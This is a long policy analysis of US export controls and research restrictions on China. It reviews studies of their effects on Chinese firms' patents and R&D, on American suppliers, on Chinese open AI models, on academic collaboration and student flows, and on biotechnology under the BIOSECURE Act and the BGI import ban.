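Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank study, matched Chinese companies that joined the list between 2013 and 2019 with others that had similar patent histories. The blacklisted companies' patent applications fell by 9.9 percent relative to the matched group. The economists then gave more weight to patents that later inventors cited more often within three years than other patents of the same kind. This quality-adjusted total fell by 14.0 percent, so the average patent became less valuable by roughly

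1 − 0.860/0.901 ≈ 4.5 percent.

By this measure, the companies were producing fewer inventions, and of slightly lower quality. Citations are an imperfect guide to quality, though, because foreign inventors might also pay less attention to a blacklisted company's work.

The whole decline came from companies that had previously worked with inventors in the United States. Companies without American partners did not file fewer patents, and by some measures filed more. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) points out that restricting access to American science can work only if Chinese inventors depend on it. The World Bank results suggest that only some companies depended on it.

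The effect on research spending is less clear. Several earlier studies found that R&D intensity, or research spending as a share of assets, rose after blacklisting. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, examined spending and assets separately for companies traded on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges. Research spending did not change significantly, but assets fell by about 6 percent. A company that spends 100 million yuan on research and owns 2 billion yuan of assets has an R&D intensity of 5 percent. If its assets shrink by 6 percent and its research spending stays the same, its R&D intensity rises to 5.3 percent.

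Government subsidies to the blacklisted companies rose by around 23 percent, which may have protected their research budgets. The fall in assets disappeared when Hayakawa and Yang used a second statistical method, so their finding that research spending stayed flat is more reliable. Their sample also excludes Huawei, which is not publicly traded. Huawei raised its research spending from 101.5 billion yuan in 2018 to 161.5 billion in 2022, even though the United States added it to the Entity List in 2019.

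Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in an early draft of *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*. They estimate that blacklisting raised a company's annual research spending by about 195 to 248 million yuan, and they also find an increase in patents. But they measure the spending change in yuan, and the blacklisted companies spent much more, averaging 684 million yuan a year against 199 million for the rest. If every company raised its spending by 10 percent, the blacklisted companies would add an average of 68 million yuan and the others only 20 million, and that difference could look like an effect of the blacklist. The patent comparison also doesn't fully account for each company's usual rate of patenting, and the blacklisted companies averaged about twice as many patents as the rest.

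The draft's summary also reports more research and patents among the blacklisted companies' Chinese suppliers, but its detailed results don't support this. Direct suppliers filed fewer patents and did not spend significantly more on research. The increases occurred at other companies in the suppliers' industries and at companies that imported the same American goods.

The largest estimated damage is financial. In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) find that blacklisting reduced companies' revenue by 58 percent, employment by 33 percent and assets by 36 percent on average over the following five years. It had no significant effect on their solvency, or ability to cover their debts.

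These losses are far larger than those Hayakawa and Yang found. One reason may be that Albertson and colleagues included privately held companies and followed them for longer. But only 149 of the 1,227 blacklisted companies had enough data, and requiring at least three years of results after listing excluded any that quickly went out of business. The data also can't show whether a company moved its work to a new, unlisted affiliate, which would make the company look much smaller than it really was. Albertson and both colleagues work for MITRE, which runs research centres for the US government.

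### Why the studies disagree

| Study | American restriction | Research spending | Patent applications | Finances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Licences for 59 product groups | Up 49.1% | Up 41.3% | Sales down 3.4% |
| Cao and colleagues | Entity List | Not estimated | Down 9.9% | Not estimated |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Entity List | No clear change | Not estimated | Assets down about 6%, by one method |
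| Liu, Ruan and Zheng | Entity List | Up | Up | No clear change in return on assets |
| Albertson and colleagues | Entity List | Not estimated | Not estimated | Revenue down 58% |

Part of the explanation is that restricting a product is a milder shock than blacklisting a company. A manufacturer that can't buy an American sensor still has its other American suppliers and research partners, its engineers know exactly what they need to replace, and anyone who makes a substitute already has a buyer. A blacklisted manufacturer has a stronger incentive to innovate but fewer resources to do it with, because it loses most of its American supplies at once and often its American partners too.

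Invention can therefore fall at a blacklisted company while rising among its potential suppliers. Cao and colleagues found a modest rise in patents in the fields that the sanctioned ones build on. This fits the growth in suppliers' patents after 2007, although the two studies disagree about the targeted companies. Together, these findings are fairly good evidence that controls push some research up the supply chain.

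The type of product also matters. Chinese engineers could plausibly replace much of the machinery on the 2007 list within a few years. Cao and colleagues found that blacklisting did less harm in industries where China was already close to the American level, which suggests that companies replace foreign technology more easily when they have less catching up to do. The most advanced lithography machines are far harder to replace. Anyone who expects the 2007 results to hold for AI chips has to explain how a Chinese company would make the chips without importing those machines.

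Patents also don't measure whether a firm can turn an invention into a working product. A chipmaker can patent a new way to etch a wafer and still throw away most of its chips as defective. None of these studies measures how close Chinese products came to foreign ones, so they can't show whether the gap closed. For AI chips, output and performance are better evidence than patents, and Huawei remained well behind Nvidia on both.

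CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* points out that China's industrial policy is older than the controls, which makes the evidence harder to interpret. A comparison group removes the effect of a national programme that helps every company equally, but not the effect of money that goes mainly to the leading companies, which Washington also tends to blacklist. Subsidies rise after blacklisting, which suggests that some of that money may be a response to the controls. If so, the controls caused some of the research by prompting the Chinese government to pay for it.

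The evidence supports a fairly narrow version of the critics' argument. Restricting ordinary industrial products probably makes Chinese companies invent more, but blacklisting probably reduces patenting at companies that relied on American partners and has no clear effect on research budgets.

### What the controls cost American suppliers

American suppliers lose customers when export controls cut them off from Chinese companies. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examined 156 American suppliers when the Commerce Department put their Chinese customers on one of its export control lists. The suppliers' share prices fell by 2.5 percent more than general market movements would explain, which cost the average supplier $857 million in market value and the whole group $130 billion.

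The suppliers also ended relationships with Chinese customers not on any list, probably because they feared those customers would resell the goods. The suppliers formed 60 to 68 percent fewer new relationships in China, and over the next three years they did not make up for the loss with new customers at home or in friendly countries. Their revenue, profits and employment fell, and banks became less willing to lend to them. Meanwhile, the Chinese companies found new suppliers in China and bought more from existing ones elsewhere.

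The $130 billion is the total that investors expected the suppliers to lose, added up over events between 2010 and 2022. It is not an annual cost, and investors may have overreacted. The study shows that the costs fall heavily on the companies whose technology the government most wants to protect, but it doesn't value any gain in security, so it can't show that the controls were a mistake.

A fall in market value doesn't necessarily mean less research. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* compared 30 leading chip companies and found no sign of harm. In the two years after the October 2022 controls, the affected companies spent 68 percent more on R&D than in the two years before, while the others spent 27 percent more. Both groups had raised their spending by about 30 percent after the United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019.

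The controls are very unlikely to have caused the faster growth after 2022. The affected companies sold chips and equipment for AI data centres just as demand for these products took off, which is also the first explanation CSIS suggests. They might have spent even more if they had kept all their Chinese customers. The 30 companies also come from a stock index's September 2024 membership, so the sample probably omits any that had shrunk badly by then.

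ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) predicted damage to American research, and that damage may already have begun at some companies. Liu, Ruan and Zheng find that patents from the American suppliers of blacklisted companies became less valuable and attracted fewer citations. The boom in AI chips has been large enough to hide any loss there. Makers of ordinary industrial electronics have more reason to worry, because they have no boom to replace their Chinese customers.

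### Whether the controls produced China's open models

Chinese AI developers have become known for models that are cheap to run and free to download. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) argue in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that American restrictions helped bring this about. A company that can't count on foreign chips or AI services has more reason to want models that need little compute and that it can run and modify itself.

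The argument that export controls spur innovation is strongest on efficiency. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, chips whose links Nvidia had slowed to comply with the 2022 rule. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe how DeepSeek reorganised how its chips shared work to compensate. This is a clear case of induced innovation, since the engineers solved a problem that the American rule had created.

The wider evidence is weaker. Jin and colleagues counted how often programmers copied projects on GitHub, a website for sharing code, in the weeks around four American policy announcements between 2022 and 2024. Weekly copies per language-model project rose by 0.143 among Chinese programmers and by 0.012 among American programmers. The difference is about one extra copy per project every eight weeks.

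The study also had no data on where the programmers were, so it used the time of day as a proxy, counting activity before 6 p.m. as Chinese and later activity as American. If the times were in universal time, as is normal for GitHub's records, a programmer copying a project at lunchtime in Berlin counted as Chinese. Other events could also explain some of the increase. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, less than four weeks after the last of the four announcements, and many people would have copied AI projects that month even without the Commerce Department's announcement.

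Jin and colleagues also report that after October 2022, Chinese researchers' output of papers on making AI cheaper to train and run rose relative to that of Americans. But they compare the number of these papers rather than their share of all AI papers. Suppose a tenth of AI papers in both countries are about efficiency, and China goes from 1,000 AI papers to 2,000 while the United States stays at 1,000. China would then gain a lead of 100 efficiency papers even if its researchers were no more interested in the subject than before.

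The link between the controls and openness is harder to establish. A developer with too few chips to serve millions of customers has a reason to publish its model and let other people run it. But the Chinese government was promoting open collaboration in policy documents in 2015, and its five-year plan adopted in 2021 explicitly encouraged open-source communities. Meta published its Llama models although it had no shortage of chips. Liang, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that publishing helped attract talented people, which would be true with or without controls. Alibaba did not publish the parameters of its Qwen3-Max model, although it faced the same restrictions as other firms in China.

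Comparing developers that the controls hurt to different degrees would provide better evidence. If the controls cause openness, Chinese companies with few chips should publish more of their best models than companies like Tencent that had stockpiled chips, and the difference should appear only after the controls began. If small developers outside China, such as Mistral in France, publish just as much, the more likely explanation is that any company behind the leaders gives models away to win users.

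The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres offers a new chance to test this, because it will hurt Chinese developers that rent chips abroad much more than those that own chips at home. Researchers could record what each group publishes now and how much of its work goes into efficiency, then check again in a year or two. Licences for the H200 allow the opposite test, since a company that publishes its models only because it lacks chips should stop publishing them once it has enough.

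## What restrictions have done to academic science

University scientists publish most of what they learn, so a government can't control their work just by stopping shipments. American officials have therefore also restricted whom scientists may teach, which institutions they may work with and what data they may share.

### How the rules reach a laboratory

If a professor in California shows a Chinese doctoral student the design of an export-controlled etching machine, the Commerce Department counts this as an export to China, even though nothing has crossed a border. This is called a deemed export, and the university may need a licence for it. The rule applies whether the student reads a file, inspects the machine or listens to an explanation. Foreigners with a green card (permanent residence) are exempt.

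Most university work avoids the rule through the exemption for fundamental research. This covers science, engineering and mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish, as long as they have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. A professor inventing a new way to etch silicon who plans to publish it can discuss it with Chinese students from the first day. But the exemption covers only the knowledge the research produces. The same professor might need a licence to show those students a chipmaker's confidential design, and would need one to send an Nvidia H100 to a colleague in Shanghai.

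The Entity List includes Chinese universities with close military ties, such as Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology. The Commerce Department keeps a separate Unverified List of foreign organisations whose use of American goods it could not check, and in April 2019 it added Renmin and Tongji universities. ChinaFile's *The U.S. Recently Erected a New Hurdle to U.S.-China Academic Cooperation* (2019) predicted that American universities would become more cautious about working with Chinese partners, even though the listing was one of the milder measures available.

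The Pentagon has its own list of foreign research institutions that it accuses of problematic activity. In July 2026 it added Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, two of China's best civilian universities, Frontado (2026) reports in *Pentagon expands blacklist to include China's top civilian universities*. The list now has 130 institutions, 88 of them Chinese, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026). China's commerce ministry (2026) accused Washington of politicising and weaponising research. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American basic research, used to consider work with listed institutions case by case. In July 2026 it decided to ban work with them and their employees, Quaggin (2026) reports in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*.

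Visa rules affect students before they reach a laboratory. In May 2020 Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military modernisation, and Biden kept the ban. CSET estimated in 2021 that the ban could block 3,000 to 5,000 students a year. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security tried to limit most foreign students to four years in the country unless they won an extension. Many doctorates take longer than that. A federal judge struck the rule down in November (Rahman, 2026, *Judge Strikes Down Trump’s New Visa Limit on Foreign Students*). The Chinese news site Ifeng (2026) reports that the department has also proposed charging universities $70,000 for each student who applies to work in the United States after graduating.

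Scientists who apply for federal grants must disclose their foreign jobs and funding. In 2022 Congress also told agencies to refuse grants to members of foreign recruitment programmes that it considers malign.

Biomedical researchers also face limits on data. In April 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, barred institutions in China and five other countries from its controlled databases, which hold sensitive data such as patients' genomes. A Justice Department rule that took effect the same month bans or restricts many deals that would give Chinese organisations genomic data on more than 100 Americans or health data on more than 10,000, even with the names removed. The rule exempts federally funded research, but the NIH ban still applies to NIH databases. Universities are still working out what the rules mean for them. The University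 of California, Los Angeles, announced a review process for shared data only in October 2026, according to the Daily Bruin's *UCLA to limit data sharing with ‘countries of concern’* (2026).

### The argument for research security

Supporters of these measures argue that some academic openness helps the Chinese armed forces, and that ordinary academic habits do nothing to prevent it. Good evidence supports the first claim. Alex Joske of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute reported in 2018 that the Chinese armed forces had sent more than 2,500 scientists and engineers to foreign universities since 2007, and that some had hidden their military ties. A visiting engineer can learn a lot that never appears in a paper, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a difficult instrument working.

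The second claim is also fairly convincing. Peer reviewers check whether a result is correct and new, and don't ask who will use it. A professor of aerodynamics who gains a talented co-author has no easy way to find out whether that person's laboratory also designs missiles. If it does, the harm falls on other people. This is a reason for a government to collect the information and publish a list. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, wants the Pentagon to expand its list of institutions linked to China's military, according to the committee's *Moolenaar Calls for Pentagon to Update Its List of PLA-Linked Institutions* (2026).

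Banning a joint project does little to protect results that the American partner will publish anyway. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, concluded in 2019 that universities could deal with many of the problems through better disclosure, and that the scale of the threat was unclear. The argument is therefore strongest for measures against hidden affiliations and the transfer of practical skills with direct military uses, and weaker for measures against an entire university like Fudan, where a cancer researcher may have nothing to do with the armed forces.

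### What the China Initiative did to Chinese research

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to catch economic spies. By late 2021 *MIT Technology Review* had counted 77 cases, of which only 19 included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Many of the others concerned scientists who had not disclosed Chinese jobs or money. A jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of lying about his part in a Chinese recruitment programme, but prosecutors never accused him of stealing secrets. The department ended the initiative in February 2022.

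The Justice Department's China Initiative frightened many scientists who faced no charges. In a 2021 survey of 1,949 researchers at top American universities, 16 percent of those who had recently done research involving China said they had unexpectedly ended or suspended a collaboration there. The most common reason they gave was that they wanted to distance themselves from Chinese partners because of the initiative.

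Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Isolation?*, measured what happened to researchers in China. They began by calculating how much each one had depended on American co-authors between 2008 and 2012:

dependence = sum over papers of (paper's share of the researcher's citations × American share of its authors).

Suppose a chemist has written two papers. One earned 30 of her 40 citations, and a quarter of its authors were American. The other had no American authors. Her score is 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 0.19, far above the Chinese average of 0.03.

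The economists then selected 23,662 researchers from the top tenth on this measure who had no European co-authors. Using the difference-in-differences method described earlier, they compared this group with 17,858 researchers who depended as heavily on Europeans and had no American co-authors. After 2018, the researchers with American ties received 6 percent fewer citations for each year's papers than they otherwise would have, a loss of about four citations. They published 9 percent fewer papers in the most-cited journals but only about 1 percent fewer papers overall. An earlier version of the study put the loss of citations at 13 percent, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain.

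These researchers found new co-authors outside the United States, but the replacements had weaker publication records. The total loss of papers in top journals was four times the American share of the lost joint papers. This makes sense if the Americans were essential, because when one of four authors drops out and the others can't finish, they lose the whole paper rather than a quarter of it.

The most-cited third of researchers lost the most, with their citations falling 13 percent, compared with 6 percent for the middle third. Chinese researchers who had relied on Americans as last authors, who in most laboratory sciences are the senior scientists who guide the project and provide the resources, published 23 percent fewer papers in top journals. Those whose American partners had played supporting roles saw little change.

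Total output fell most in materials science, energy, pharmacology and chemical engineering. Papers in top journals fell in most fields, with larger losses in physics, chemistry and the life sciences, especially biochemistry and pharmaceuticals. Aghion and colleagues found bigger losses in fields Americans dominated, presumably because good substitutes were harder to find. Medicine showed little effect, but that result is hard to interpret because the pandemic disrupted medical publishing and encouraged some joint work.

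The study has other weaknesses. The two groups followed similar trends before 2018 only when the economists adjusted for differences such as field, seniority and past output, so the result depends on those adjustments. Other restrictions began in the same year, so the estimate includes their effects too. In 2024, Li and Wang used a similar design and found a considerably smaller effect.

China's overall loss is even harder to estimate. The table shows how the American contribution to Chinese research changed, with each joint paper counted in proportion to its foreign authors.

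| Share of Chinese researchers' output | American, 2017 | American, 2021 | European, 2017 | European, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 3.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Citations | 7% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Papers in top journals | 12% | 7% | 6% | 6% |

Aghion and colleagues estimate that China lost about 20 percent of its papers in top journals. They multiply the five-point fall in those journals by four, the ratio they found for individual researchers. But that ratio comes from the 5 percent of researchers who depended most on Americans, and others may have replaced their partners more easily. They also attribute the entire fall to American policy, although the pandemic closed borders in the same years. The loss among only the researchers in the study was about 1 percent of China's papers in top journals. The true figure is probably between these two, and China's total output kept growing.

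### What happened to scientists in the United States

In August 2018 the NIH began asking universities about scientists it suspected of hiding foreign ties. Jeffrey Mervis reported in *Science* that by early 2023 the agency had pursued 246 scientists, 103 of whom had lost their jobs. About four in five identified as Asian. The agency had a legitimate reason to ask, because a scientist with a secret second job may be charging two governments for the same work, but failing to report a job is a different offence from passing on secrets.

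To study the wider effect, Jia, Roberts and colleagues followed more than 113,000 scientists in the United States from 2010 to 2021, comparing those who had worked with partners in China with those whose partners were in other countries. Their 2024 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* reported that after the investigations began, scientists with partners in China became less productive relative to the others. The difference was larger when citations were taken into account, and in fields that received more NIH money and did more joint work with China. The study can't completely separate the effect of the investigations from that of the China Initiative, which started three months later.

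Aghion and colleagues describe the loss per scientist as similar in size to the one they found in China, but this is inconsistent with their conclusion, where they write that American researchers with Chinese partners "do not appear to be affected". The study by Jia and colleagues is better evidence because it examined the Americans directly.

In *Building a Wall Around Science*, Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) studied careers as well as papers, using scientists' online CVs and identifying people of Chinese descent by their names. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 15 percent less likely to choose an American doctoral programme, relative to other students. Those who came became 4 percent less likely to stay after graduating. In both cases more of them went to other English-speaking countries, so better universities in China can't be the whole explanation.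 Ethnically Chinese students from outside China also avoided the United States, which suggests that fear or hostility kept students away, as well as formal rules.

Ethnically Chinese scientists already working in the United States published 2 to 6 percent less than similar colleagues after 2016. The rate at which they stopped publishing altogether rose by 7 percent, for example from 50 in every 1,000 a year to 53 or 54. In the 2021 survey, half of the scientists of Chinese descent reported considerable fear of government surveillance, compared with 12 percent of the others.

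Flynn and colleagues also found that Chinese scientists began to use less American work. The share of their references that went to American papers fell by 4 to 7 percent, and by 10 to 12 percent for recent papers. American scientists cited Chinese work as much as before. Chinese researchers who had relied heavily on American papers did not publish less. This is compatible with Aghion's findings, because Aghion's team found a loss mainly in quality, and because scientists can still read a foreign colleague's papers after they stop working together.

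### Who lost more

China probably lost more research than the United States. In 2018 about 146,000 researchers in China were working with Americans, while 99,000 in the United States were working with Chinese partners. Chinese scientists also made up more of the authors on joint papers, so about 50 percent more of China's output was at risk than of the United States'. The United States also lost students and scientists who would have spent their careers there, and some of that loss will take decades to show up in publications.

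None of these studies measures how much harmful transfer the restrictions prevented. If the restrictions ended 1,000 joint projects, citations would fall by the same amount whether 50 of those projects or none would have helped the Chinese armed forces. A shortage of Chinese papers on drug chemistry does little for American security, though an American official might count China's lost papers as a success. The government could learn more by having experts with security clearance examine a random sample of cancelled projects and judge what each would have revealed beyond the published results.

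### The science agreement and the 2026 grants rule

The United States and China signed a science and technology agreement in 1979 to help their government agencies work together. One result was a study of nearly 250,000 Chinese women in the 1990s, which found that folic acid pills prevent many cases of spina bifida and similar birth defects. The agreement lapsed in August 2024, and the two governments renewed it that December for five years. It now covers only basic research and has new terms on researchers' safety and equal access to data. It excludes critical and emerging technologies, which leaves out most joint work on AI and much of biotechnology. The direct effect on universities is small, because professors never needed the agreement to work with colleagues in the other country.

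A rule that the White House Office of Management and Budget proposed on 29 May 2026 would matter much more. It would bar scientists from using federal awards for any collaboration with China or a range of other countries, unless Congress or a political appointee allowed it. Since 2011 the Wolf Amendment has stopped NASA from funding bilateral projects with China. The new rule would apply to all federal grants and to multilateral projects as well (Zhang 2026, *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research*). An American physicist might have to leave a consortium of a thousand scientists because one of them works in Beijing.

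The campaign group Stand Up for Science argues that the rule would also disqualify grant-funded work from the fundamental research exemption, because the scientists would have accepted a restriction imposed for security reasons. If the Commerce Department agreed, a university might need licences for ordinary conversations with its foreign students. But the department could just as reasonably decide that a limit on partners is not a limit on publication, and leave the exemption in place.

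The proposal attracted nearly half a million public comments. *The Washington Post* analysed 50,000 and found 88 percent negative, according to Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), although people who dislike a rule are more likely to comment. Chinese experts told the newspaper that the restrictions would not fatally damage Chinese science and could backfire on the United States. Congress has blocked the rule until 11 December 2026, and biologists are lobbying for an extension, according to AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026). The NSF had planned to adopt similar changes early but dropped the plan in November, according to van Deelen's *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (2026).

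### Students and AI researchers

The number of Chinese students in the United States peaked at about 373,000 in 2019/20 and has fallen every year since. In its annual count, the Institute of International Education found 254,458 in 2025/26, down 4 percent from the year before (Childs 2026). The number of graduate students, who matter most for research, fell 5 percent to 114,043. The pandemic, high tuition fees and better Chinese universities all contributed, so research security can't explain the whole drop of nearly a third since the peak.

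The number of doctoral students from all foreign countries rose by 3 percent that year, while the number of master's students fell by 22 percent. Laboratories depend much more on doctoral students than on master's students, so the headline figures overstate the immediate damage to research. The next year looks worse. Ifeng reports that a preliminary survey of more than 800 American institutions in autumn 2026 found 15 percent fewer foreign graduate students.

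AI researchers in the two countries still write papers together. *Wired* found that 141 of 5,290 papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had authors at both American and Chinese institutions in 2025, compared with 134 of 4,497 in 2024. That is about 3 percent in both years. AI research needs few controlled materials or patient records, which may make it easier to continue across borders than work in the life sciences.

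However, fewer of the best AI researchers are choosing the United States. The think tank MacroPolo tracked researchers who wrote leading NeurIPS papers and found that the share working in the United States fell from 59 percent in 2019 to 42 percent in 2022, while China's share rose from 11 to 28 percent. China's AI industry was growing fast in those years, so American restrictions may explain only a little of this shift. Researchers who had already settled in the United States mostly stayed. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions in 2025. Flynn and colleagues found the same pattern among doctoral students, who became much less likely to come to the United States but only slightly less likely to stay.

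## Whether biotechnology can be restricted in the same way

Chip controls work, to the extent they do, because Chinese companies need American technology. In biotechnology, American drug companies often depend on China, where they buy research, ingredients and whole medicines. Congress and the Trump administration have begun to restrict biotechnology anyway. Their approach resembles the strategy in the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025), which is to "make America innovate faster, and slow China down".

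To speed up innovation, the commission asked for at least $15 billion over five years, a White House office to coordinate policy, simpler rules for new products and a network of plants where companies could test large-scale production. To slow China down, it wanted Congress to stop companies that work with the national security agencies or the health department from using certain Chinese suppliers, and to keep Americans' biological data out of China. It accepted that these restrictions would sometimes mean turning down an attractive investment or paying more.

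The commission illustrates the danger with a hypothetical in which researchers in Shanghai discover a cure for cancer, the Chinese government withholds it during a crisis over Taiwan, and desperate Americans demand that their government abandon the island. The scenario is less convincing than it seems, because a patent has to describe a drug well enough for other experts to make it, and American law lets the government use any patented invention if it pays compensation. Other manufacturers could copy the cure, although patients would suffer while those manufacturers set up production, which might take months for a pill and much longer for a treatment made of living cells.

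The United States also depends on China for biotechnology, and it could reduce that dependence without slowing Chinese research. The commission treats reducing dependence and slowing Chinese research as a single aim, but a measure can easily achieve one without the other.

### How biology differs from chips

No machine in biology is as hard to replace as ASML's lithography machines. Illumina long dominated gene sequencing, but China's MGI Tech now sells competing machines. China felt secure enough to ban imports of Illumina's sequencers in March 2025, and lifted the ban that November. The closest thing to a chokepoint is probably advanced measuring instruments, such as mass spectrometers and electron microscopes, which a few American, European and Japanese companies make. A laboratory without them could often use older models, though it would work more slowly.

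Living cells also copy themselves. A frozen vial holds around 10 million cells, and a full 15,000-litre tank holds about 1.5 × 10¹⁴, so the cells have to double

log₂(1.5 × 10¹⁴ / 10⁷) ≈ 24 times.

Unlike Nvidia chips, the hamster cells that make most antibody drugs can be grown from a sample. They double about once a day, so the cells from one vial can multiply to fill a production tank in less than four weeks.

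Keeping the culture in a tank that size healthy takes skill, but Chinese contractors already have it, partly because American customers have paid them to do this work for years. Cao and colleagues found that blacklisting did less harm in industries where China was already close to the American level. China runs more clinical trials than the United States, so it is surely close in much of biotechnology.

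US dependence on China also complicates restrictions. Doshi (2026), in *America's Drug Supply Chain*, told a Senate committee that the United States had developed a "rare earths" problem in medicine, largely because its own companies preferred cheap suppliers, and that the problem would soon reappear in biotechnology. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Pharma Choke Point* (2026), which Doshi co-wrote, calls the threat equal to the one from rare earths. If so, Washington should be careful about provoking China before the United States has other suppliers.

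China's biotechnology industry also depends on the United States, mainly for customers. American customers provided about two-thirds of WuXi AppTec's revenue in 2024. This is why most American restrictions on biotechnology limit what Americans may buy or fund, whereas the chip controls limit what China may buy.

### The BIOSECURE Act and WuXi AppTec

Trump signed the BIOSECURE Act on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence law. Once it takes effect, federal agencies may not buy biotechnology equipment or services from a "biotechnology company of concern". They also may not sign, extend or renew a contract with a supplier that uses such a company's equipment or services to carry out that contract. Similar limits apply to federal grants. Arnold & Porter's *The BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law in the United States* (2025) describes three ways for a company to end up on the list:

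- The Pentagon lists it as a Chinese military company, and the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) determines that it is involved in biotechnology equipment or services.
- OMB finds that a foreign adversary's government controls it, that it works in biotechnology and that it poses a security risk. The risk can come from military ties, from giving that government people's genetic or similar molecular data, or from collecting such data without consent.
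- OMB designates it as the parent, subsidiary, affiliate or successor of a listed company, if it meets certain criteria.

The 2024 version of the bill named WuXi AppTec, WuXi Biologics, BGI and two related companies, while the final Act names none. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), a company that OMB designates on its own findings has 90 days to contest the decision before OMB publishes it. A company from the Pentagon's list gets no such opportunity and can only ask OMB to remove it later.

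The Pentagon added WuXi AppTec to its list of Chinese military companies on 8 June 2026. Serebrov reports in *Wuxi Apptec insists it’s ‘not a Chinese military company’* that the company called the designation "mistaken and baseless" in an open letter to its partners and promised to appeal. OMB still has to make its own determination, but that looks like a formality because WuXi plainly provides biotechnology services.

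The commission calls WuXi AppTec the "Huawei equivalent for biotechnology" and says it has passed American intellectual property to the Chinese government. WuXi denied a similar accusation in 2024, and the public has not seen the underlying evidence. The comparison with Huawei is also misleading in one respect, because Washington cut Huawei off from chips it couldn't make, whereas the BIOSECURE Act threatens WuXi with the loss of customers. The Act could seriously damage WuXi, but its chemists and laboratories would still be there, and Chinese drug companies might get their services more cheaply.

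### What one drug company would have to change

A hypothetical company in Boston sells $400 million of a hormone drug each year. WuXi AppTec makes the active ingredient, a short protein called a peptide. The company sells $16 million of the drug to the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and the rest through ordinary pharmacies and hospitals.

The company's lawyers would first ask whether the Act covers the ingredient. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the definition concerns equipment and services for work on "biological material", and chemists can make a peptide without any living cells. If OMB decides that the ingredient is covered, the company could lose its VA contract, but most of its other sales would be unaffected. Medicaid rebate agreements and Medicare's agreements on pharmacy drugs aren't procurement contracts. Congress also added a clause protecting payments under Medicaid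 and Medicare Part B, which covers drugs that doctors administer.

Tiber Creek Group's *Fiscal Year 2026 NDAA* (2025) sets out the order of events. If every agency takes all the time the Act allows, the dates are as follows.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| OMB publishes the list | 18 December 2026 |
| OMB issues guidance, within 180 days | 16 June 2027 |
| Officials revise the federal procurement rules, within a year | June 2028 |
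| The ban begins for companies from the Pentagon's list, 60 days later | August 2028 |
| Protection for older contracts ends, five years after the revision | June 2033 |

Arnold & Porter thinks the ban could begin as early as 2027 if the agencies move faster. Either way, the company could keep relying on a WuXi contract signed before the ban began until the five years ran out. It would have about six and a half years from the list's publication to switch suppliers. That should be enough for most products, though some companies in the BIO survey thought switching could take eight years.

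To move, the company has to choose a new manufacturer, teach it the process, make test batches and show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the ingredient is the same. Suppose this costs $20 million, and the new manufacturer charges $5 million a year more than WuXi. Over five years the total is

20 + (5 × 5) = $45 million.

If the VA contract earns a profit of $12 million a year, or $60 million over the same five years, the company should switch. If the contract earns only $6 million a year, the company would do better to drop it, and the VA would have to find another drug or waive the ban. A waiver lasts a year and can be extended once, by 180 days.

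These costs are invented, but they show how the Act could affect small and large products differently. Many companies may leave WuXi before the law requires it. Akin Gump's *BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law* (2025) describes the ban as seemingly narrow but predicts that commercial partners will quickly abandon listed companies. A company hoping to be acquired, for example, wouldn't want the buyer to inherit its ties to a listed company.

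### The import ban on BGI

On 28 October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security announced a ban on imports from BGI Group, a gene-sequencing company in Shenzhen, and from two companies it controls, BGI Genomics and MGI Tech. The department acted under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act of 2021, under which customs officers presume that forced labour went into anything a listed company makes unless the importer proves otherwise.

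The department alleged that the companies either bought materials from Xinjiang, in western China, or worked with the regional government to recruit or move forced labourers from Uyghur and other minorities. It also alleged that the companies supported genetic testing there that helped the government watch and repress those minorities. BGI denied using forced labour and has long said it has no access to Americans' genetic data, according to Tang (2026), in *US bans imports from 3 Chinese biotech companies over forced labor allegations*. China's commerce ministry called the ban "political manipulation" and promised "necessary measures".

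*Washington weaponizing blacklist by targeting biotech* (2026), a column in the state newspaper China Daily, objects that the law makes companies prove their innocence and is really meant to exclude competitors. The first complaint is accurate, but the Chinese government makes independent inspections in Xinjiang almost impossible, so an ordinary standard of proof would also protect guilty companies.

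The suspicion about motives has some basis. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Bans Imports From Three Chinese Genomic Companies* (2026), Representative John Moolenaar welcomed the ban by calling BGI a "state-controlled DNA collection company and a national security threat" before mentioning forced labour. Mixed motives don't make the allegations false. If BGI opened its suppliers to credible inspectors and they found no forced labour, a government concerned only with forced labour would lift the ban, so whether the US did so would be a good test of its motives.

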